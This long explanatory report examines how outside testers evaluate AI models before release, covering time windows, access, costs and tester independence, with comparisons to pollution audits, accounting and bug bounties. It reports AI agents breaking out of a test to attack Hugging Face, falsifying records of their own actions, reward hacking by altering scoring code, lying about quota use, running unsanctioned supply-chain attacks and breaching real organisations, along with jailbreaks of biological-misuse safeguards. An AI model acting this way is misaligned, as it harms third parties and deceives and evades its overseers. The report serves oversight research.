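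Some tests also take longer to prepare because the old ones have become too easy. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. He said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to build it responsibly, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A team can do this work before it receives a model, but only if it has the money in advance.

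Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because outside testing is voluntary for companies. Because companies choose whether to share their unreleased models, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." This may make testers reluctant to ask for more time.

### Why developers keep windows short

A longer testing window can delay a release, and the developer's staff have to oversee the work while it lasts, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Anthropic has said that it had to provide significant science and engineering support for its work with METR. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI kept windows short to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

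A more technical reason is that developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. If testers start 20 business days early, the version they examine may differ too much from the one customers get. A short window just before release avoids this but leaves the developer little time to fix what testers find.

Developers handle the same problem in their own tests by testing repeatedly. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, some of them without safety training, as well as the final candidate. Different versions did best in different areas, so Anthropic used the highest score from any version. An outside tester given only one version might get one that is weak in the area it tests.

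Outsiders could work in a similar way if they got an early version to prepare on and a later one for the final measurements. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and GPT-4o's red-teamers had several. Testers could fix their software and develop attacks on the early version, and would then need only a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. This would take more computing. Testers could also miss a new behaviour that appeared only at the end of training, unless they kept some time for open-ended work on the final version.

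Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gives another reason to start testing earlier. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that a capable model pursuing its own goals could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier. On his view, testers who arrive in the last week before release are late even if they have enough time to run their tests.

### Three visits to OpenAI

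In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a hacking test found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers learned about the agents' behaviour while working at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They wrote a report for OpenAI after each visit, so readers can see from their account what they would have missed by stopping earlier.

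Their main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate.

| Visit | Data | What the investigators could do | Main gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Interview about eight researchers and check small samples of transcripts | Whether the data were complete |
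| 5–6 August | Mostly the same, with answers about how OpenAI had selected it | Decode shared files, estimate when actions happened, and search all 285 or so transcripts | Most of the activity in the attack, and how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set | Trace nearly all messages to their authors and reconstruct the agents' joint projects | A small share of the activity, and questions outside the agreed scope |

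The first visit produced a report without confident conclusions. The investigators received the full copy of the message board late on the last day and had almost no time to use it. They also didn't know how OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts, or what was missing from them.

The second visit comes closest here to testing the effect of extra time alone, because the data hardly changed. The investigators learned much more about how the agents reasoned about right and wrong and how they organised their communication. They also discovered that their transcripts left out much of the activity. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

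After the third visit, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, although six of those matches were less certain. They estimate that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The more complete set changed several of their conclusions:

- They learned that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The cases they found were small experiments, but they affect how far anyone can trust the transcripts as evidence.
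- They had been unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They now found large joint projects, some with hundreds of agents, and could put the events in order.
- They had taken a word that kept appearing in the messages for a phase of one of these projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that assigned work to many others.

All the graphs in the published report, and most of its analysis, use the data from the third visit. Extra days with the first 285 transcripts could not have supplied the missing 70% of the activity. The investigators had asked for a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI said that assembling it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing set. OpenAI provided most of what the investigators wanted only after the second visit had shown how incomplete the data were, so that visit was useful partly because it gave them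 evidence for a better request.

OpenAI also raised the investigators' computing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. At the highest rate, the 17.75 billion tokens in the hacking example would take about 45 minutes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Even with six days, they could not have searched the material in the same way on an ordinary budget.

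The six days also understate the total work. Three people on site for six days make 18 person-days, but the investigators also wrote and revised the report elsewhere. They published it on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the terms.

### What stayed out of reach

The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun them under different circumstances to see whether they would do it again. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask its staff for data.

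The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, its own investigation, and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's systems. It also excluded whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had led to the behaviour. A longer visit on the same terms would not have answered these questions.

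Time limited what the investigators could do with their data. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but had no time to read much of the analysis from several of them. They decoded 4,489 files that the agents had shared but opened or ran far fewer. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, but the investigators didn't examine the ends of those transcripts to find out why.

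Wijk and colleagues also had to keep on good terms with OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. They say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. They acknowledge that concern that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

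### Leaving the reading to AI agents

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so even if all 1,300 transcripts were that short, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, wrote summaries and selected passages for people to check.

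The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The search for falsified records missed some known examples, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

The agents' summaries could also mislead. The agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could check only some of the summaries against the transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

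The choice of model created a further risk, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them about what it read, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for part of the reading might have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had allowed its transcripts to be sent outside the company.

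The results were more reliable where the investigators could check them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the agents wrote software to estimate them from occasional clues, such as a command that displayed the date. The investigators tested the software by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing each with its estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, which broadly matched the estimates. The test with hidden times worked best where clues were plentiful, so it provides less evidence of accuracy in the long gaps between clues.

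No similar check existed for most judgements about what an agent intended or how important an event was. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful summaries. They also say an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents.

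## Failures that outsiders found, failures that developers found, and failures both missed

Wijk and colleagues investigated a failure that everyone already knew about. It is harder to establish whether outsiders or developers are better at finding failures before they do harm. A fair comparison would have both test the same version of a model in the same period, and would need a dated record of what the developer already knew. The developer could create that record by sealing a list of known failures before the outsiders started work, but no developer seems to have published one.

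Without such a list, a "new" finding from outsiders could be a kind of failure the developer had never considered, another example of a familiar kind, or a better estimate of how often a known failure happens. All three are useful, but only the first is strong evidence of a blind spot in the developer's testing.

### Cheating and invented actions in o3

Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, METR tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which doesn't give the number of METR testers. OpenAI also shared some of its own results to help METR interpret what it saw. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's caveat that it tested the model in a fairly short time and only with simple agent software.

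While measuring o3's abilities, METR noticed that the model sometimes cheated, for example by altering the program that scored its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out to at least 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

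At that rate, even a very short test would have revealed the problem, but measuring its extent took far more reading. METR first inspected research runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This turned up many more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

That method didn't work on the general tasks, where scores are capped, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two cases turned up with both methods, two only with the flagging model and one only with the high-score method. The overlap between the methods gives an estimated total of six cases, one more than METR found, but five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. METR concluded that its published rates might be serious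 underestimates.

METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood its instructions. It showed o3 one of o3's own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. Adding a warning against cheating to one task made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. A small team with black-box access could have run all of these tests.

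OpenAI already knew about reward hacking. METR cites earlier OpenAI research in which training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR added evidence of how common the cheating was in this model and how little plain instructions helped. Its figures come from an early checkpoint, although it saw similar behaviour in the released version.

OpenAI then helped METR check the finding against o3's hidden reasoning. It ran METR's cheating detector on 2,752 of METR's past queries and returned the 15 with the highest scores, plus ten random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the detector had correctly picked out reasoning about cheating. An outsider can therefore get evidence from a model's reasoning without seeing all of it. But these 25 examples can't show how common the cheating is, because most were chosen for their high scores.

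In the same month, Transluce reported a failure that METR's tasks weren't designed to catch. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes how o3 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on its own computer, and defended the claims when questioned. Transluce's researchers found this by talking to the model and having an automated investigator do the same, which didn't require access to the model's internals.

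OpenAI's system card reports how often models made up answers to two sets of factual questions, one of which has 4,000 questions. On the other set, which is about people, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why. Asking ten times as many such questions would have measured those rates more precisely but wouldn't have shown whether o3 lies about its own actions.

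The tests OpenAI reported had a gap, but its staff may have known about the problem anyway. The same card describes a test in which Apollo told an agent not to change a computing quota. The agent changed it, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

### Two government teams test ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and draw on a user's other accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked before it attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration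 attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections would block attempts to exploit them. CAISI's team, which had expertise in both conventional computer security and AI agents, found the serious attack only after further analysis. A team with only one of those skills, or with no time left after its first conclusion, might have reported the flaws as harmless.

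There is unusually good evidence that these flaws were new to OpenAI. The company called them novel, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes the government testers' findings at OpenAI and Anthropic as previously undiscovered. The quick repair also suggests that OpenAI hadn't knowingly left the flaws unfixed. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of CAISI's team or the hours it worked. Because CAISI attacked the released product, it may also have had time that OpenAI's own testers lacked before release.

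AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, testing the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI access to prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately, and it didn't ban AISI's accounts for suspicious requests.

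AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, attacks that work for many forbidden requests, and others described faults in how OpenAI had configured the product. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement of the rules and the training of its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings while developing it. A real attacker who set off that many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing.

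Some of these failures would be very hard to find without AISI's access, so the number of reports is weak evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. Outsiders also can't compare how much AISI and other testers found per hour, because AISI's hours aren't public. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other internal and external tests of its biological safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI concluded that continuing this kind of work can be more valuable than a single test before release, which is plausible because AISI could attack each repair in turn.

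### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

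AISI used a different test and got the opposite ranking. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems depend on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off.

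Both sets of results could be right. A model may have learned to respect limits in one kind of exercise without applying the lesson to another. Astra is also a better hacker than Sol, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have attempted without success. With the filters on, customers may see the behaviour less often.

If the runs are independent, a failure that occurs in 29.2% of them has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. Ten runs would therefore probably have been enough once AISI had thought of the right scenario and built it. OpenAI could have repeated its own test thousands of times and still recorded no failures.

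OpenAI knew about this behaviour by the time it released Astra. Socket reports that the system card covered independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, but that the launch announcement didn't mention these tests. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour before outsiders told them. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to stress that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

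### What developers found

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra discovered and combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded from this and similar results that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Outside experts with access to the model and a large token budget might have reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI could tighten its controls on internal use as soon as it suspected the problem, long before outside testing would normally have begun.

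Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had shown that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report. An outsider could probably have found this without OpenAI's logs, since AISI found similar behaviour in the previous version in simulations, but would still have needed access to the unreleased model and a scenario in which it overstepped. Internal logs would have been more useful for showing how often it did so in employees' everyday work.

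On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An outside tester had no practical way to find these break-ins without Anthropic's records. The organisations themselves might have noticed an attack but would have struggled to identify the attacker. Anthropic had the records but did not disclose the break-ins quickly, as more than three months passed between the start of April and the announcement.

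An outsider can sometimes find the same tendency in its own records. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine hacking test. The agents being tested had access to the open internet, and AISI had disabled some of their safety filters. AISI found that they had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 of these actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes two of them to Sol.

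AISI could see the transfers because it ran the agents on its own systems and monitored the network. A tester who can use a model only through a chat window has no network traffic to examine. The incident was also a lapse by AISI, because the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI says it may have contributed by not telling the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

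METR collected similar cases from several developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Much of the evidence came from the companies, so they presumably already knew about many of the incidents. The report showed the public that the problem wasn't confined to one developer.

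### Two failures that got past everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its standard test results had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

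More testing of the same kind would probably have made the update look safer. Many people like flattery, so a larger trial would mainly have measured their approval more precisely. A small set of conversations designed to invite flattery might have caught the problem, and an outside team with black-box access could have written one. But OpenAI reserved outside red-teaming for larger releases, so outsiders probably had no chance to test the update before customers got it. The staff who had doubts came closest to finding the failure, but they had no measurement to counter the good results.

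The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did more damage. Agents began breaking out of their test environment on 9 July and carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. They also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

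The attack took place during a hacking test, so running that test more often would have given the agents more chances to attack someone. Tests of one agent at a time couldn't have shown what hundreds of agents would do together. Outsiders who test released models never see the internal research model that most of these agents ran on.

Yet testers already knew about much of this behavior. METR had described o3's cheating a year earlier, and its report in May had covered escapes from test environments. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of the test still failed to contain it. Better isolation and someone watching the network traffic might have stopped the attack, even without any new finding about the models.

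After the attack, METR asked developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

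### Developers as outside testers

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some external safeguards relaxed. Both companies had plenty of money, skilled staff and tests they had already developed, but as outsiders, each could see less of the other's models than of its own.

OpenAI found that its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often than Anthropic's Claude models on questions they had to answer without browsing, but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall. Claude Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering. Each model also did unusually well or badly on particular groups of tests.

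Anthropic published its half of the exercise as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also found some flattery in every model it studied from either company, except o3.

Some of these findings were not new to OpenAI, which had already reported o3's made-up answers in its April system card. The uneven results are more informative because they suggest that even a rich developer can learn from another team's tests. But no small team took part, so the exercise doesn't show how much the two companies' money and staff contributed to the results.

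### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also check a developer's argument that its model is safe. Anthropic makes such arguments in risk reports, and METR has reviewed them with access to non-public material. In October 2025 METR published a review of a pilot report on sabotage, and in March 2026 it published a review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. In both, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model was very low but not negligible. It also disputed parts of the reasoning.

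In the second review, METR warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed. The reviews added a second opinion on the overall risk and some specific criticisms, but nothing they found overturned Anthropic's conclusion.

Reviewing a developer's argument takes skilled readers and the developer's cooperation, but much less computing than repeating the tests, so it suits a small team. A reviewer who relies on the developer's evidence can notice a weak inference or a missing test, but can't easily tell what the missing test would have found.

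### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders have more reason to publish a striking failure than a test that found nothing. Suppose 20 teams test a model and three find something new. If only those three publish, readers won't know about the other 17. METR's work on o3 is a partial exception, because METR also reported that it saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging and didn't think the model posed a significant catastrophic risk.

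The failures that developers find are probably even less visible, because staff can fix a failure during training without ever describing it. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to produce attacks and then trains its models to resist them. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one set of hijacking tests, up from 96.23%, which means successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI's own tools found many of the weaknesses behind that improvement, but these don't appear as separate cases in any public list.

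Developers also choose what goes in a system card and what goes in the announcement that most people read, as the launch of Astra showed. Their contracts with outside testers often give them a say in what those testers publish too.

Failures that harm another organisation are harder to conceal because the victim can report them. The public record therefore probably overrepresents dramatic incidents and underrepresents failures that nobody noticed. The cases prove that outsiders sometimes find failures that developers miss, but they can't show how often this happens.

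### The argument over in-house testing

Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that a developer's own staff can't test enough, because people use general-purpose AI systems in so many ways and settings that no single company has the range of expertise to anticipate every failure. They call for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose systems may share the flaw.

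In its account of outside testing, OpenAI accepts part of the paper's argument, though it doesn't respond to the paper directly. It says outsiders protect it against blind spots and the temptation to confirm its own conclusions. But it prefers to choose the testers itself, and it imposes strict security conditions on sensitive access. For work like the gpt-oss tests, it prefers to have outsiders review its tests rather than repeat them.

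The o3 and ChatGPT agent cases give each side some support. Transluce needed only conversations with o3, and CAISI attacked a product already on sale, so developers could probably get more findings like these from uninvited testers. AISI's work on biological safeguards depended on access that no developer could sensibly give to strangers. Neither approach would have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face, because the harm began inside the developer's own test.

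## Time pressure and independence in other kinds of auditing

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that randomly assigns which AI developers choose their own outside testers. The closest evidence comes from India, where economists ran such an experiment with factories and their pollution auditors. Studies of accountants, usability testers and bug hunters provide weaker evidence about what people skip when they run out of time and how much separate teams' findings overlap.

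### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them textile factories.

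Under the old system, an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the average price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

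The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
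- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the results for particulates (soot and dust) from factory boilers. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

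| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the particulate limit, but re-checks found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Rough estimates from the study's averages suggest that auditors also missed fewer violations. For every 100 violations found in the re-checks, auditors reported about 35 under the old system and about 86 under the new one.

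Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Under the old system, auditors had failed to report many violations they were able to find.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The difference in averages is also partly due to a few extremely high readings under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The evidence that the new system reduced pollution is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made reporting more honest.

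### Four changes at once

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some re-checks. If nobody checks the readings, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

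Two comparisons give weak evidence about the effects of the separate parts of the new system, since neither was randomised. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, while those under the old system stayed flat. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

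Anthropic has said that funding for outside testers should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. The Gujarat experiment supports that proposal only in combination with the experiment's other changes, because it didn't test central payment by itself. A central fund would do much less if developers still chose the testers.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that the amount of business at stake matters as well as who pays.

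### What accountants skip when time runs short

Gujarat's auditors were short of money as well as independence. Research on financial auditors deals more directly with time pressure. Accounting firms budget hours for each part of an audit, and researchers ask auditors what they do when the hours aren't enough. Researchers usually call the bad practices "dysfunctional behaviour". These include premature sign-off, which means marking a step as complete without finishing it, and working extra hours without recording them.

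Willett and Page surveyed newly qualified accountants in England and Wales for *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, and found "an appreciable incidence" of practices similar to premature sign-off. *Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) found that such behaviour rose sharply among auditors in Ireland as they came to see their budgets as almost impossible to meet. A slightly tight budget may therefore do little harm compared with an almost impossible one.

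The pattern also appears in small firms. Svanström (2016), in *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour*, surveyed 235 certified auditors at such firms in Sweden. Those who felt more time pressure reported more dysfunctional behaviour, and those who took part in more training reported less.

If staff finish the work in their own time and don't record the hours, a tight budget looks adequate, and managers may set the same one next year. Svanberg and Öhman (2013), in *Auditors' time pressure*, found more unrecorded time where budget pressure was higher, but no link between unrecorded time and the firm's ethical culture. The few published figures on effort in AI testing could be too low for the same reason, since a tester who works through the weekend to meet a release date may still report a five-day window.

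AI testers' time pressure often comes from a release date rather than a budget of hours, and accountants distinguish between the two. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison asked auditors about both in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*. Senior auditors reported deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. Junior staff reported the two about equally often. More staff can relieve a tight budget of hours, but they may not help with a deadline if a test takes a long time to run.

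All these results come from surveys, which have two weaknesses. People may not admit to cutting corners, so the true rates may be higher. An auditor who cuts corners for other reasons may also blame the budget afterwards, so a survey could show a link between pressure and shortcuts even if pressure caused none of them. In an experiment, researchers avoid the second problem by setting the amount of time themselves. They can also measure the errors that people miss, whereas surveys usually cover only skipped steps.

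The difference matters because an auditor can skip a step without missing an error. In *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, Coram, Ng and Woodliff consider time pressure together with the risk that the accounts are wrong. This is sensible because a shortcut in a low-risk area does little harm. The study of sabotaged AI research suggested that more time doesn't always help people find errors.

The accounting studies are good evidence that people under extreme time pressure leave work undone, but they can't be used to estimate how many more failures an AI tester would find with another week. AI testers can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas most accountants have to sign an opinion on the accounts.

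### Separate teams with the same task

If time is short, a second team might add more than a longer visit by the first. How much it adds depends on how much the teams' findings overlap, which few fields have measured. Usability testing, in which people look for product features that confuse users, is one of them.

Rolf Molich, a Danish usability specialist, has organised a series of comparisons in which several teams test the same product separately. In one that he and his colleagues published in 2004 as *Comparative usability evaluation*, teams from nine organisations tested Hotmail, Microsoft's email website. Of the 310 different problems they reported, 232 (75%) appeared in only one team's report, and only two appeared in the reports of six or more teams. Some of the problems that only one team found were serious.

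The teams chose their own methods, which explains part of the difference. But even when most of the teams gave users the same task, about 70% of the findings were each reported by only one team. A company that hired just one of these teams would have missed most of the problems.

This small overlap doesn't prove that every extra team was worth its cost. Some of the problems may have been false alarms or too minor for the other teams to mention. Someone also had to decide when two descriptions referred to the same problem, and a stricter matching rule produces more unique findings.

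In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao, Grossklags and Chuang studied bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls too quickly for higher rewards to make up for it. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found. Companies benefit from attracting as many researchers as possible, because a larger crowd has a wider range of expertise.

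This is probably because each person has a limited set of methods. Once a tester has found what those methods can uncover, more hours on the same software add little, but someone with different methods can still find flaws easily. Similarly, the small team in the earlier example is good at finding failures the developer misses.

Bounty programmes encourage more varied searching than most AI testing does. They usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so searchers have a reason to look where others aren't. A developer that gives five outside organisations the same list of risks removes much of that incentive.

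### Developers choose their testers

AI developers still pick their own outside testers, the same arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. Gujarat's factories could choose a lenient auditor, but the law required them to be audited. AI developers have even more power in this respect because they can usually decline outside testing altogether. Testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

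Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of this pressure, because a tester could still lose access to the next model after an unfavourable report. In Gujarat, the researchers removed the factories' control over both payment and the choice of auditor. Random assignment would be hard to copy in AI testing without a law, or at least a promise by developers to accept whichever qualified tester they were given.

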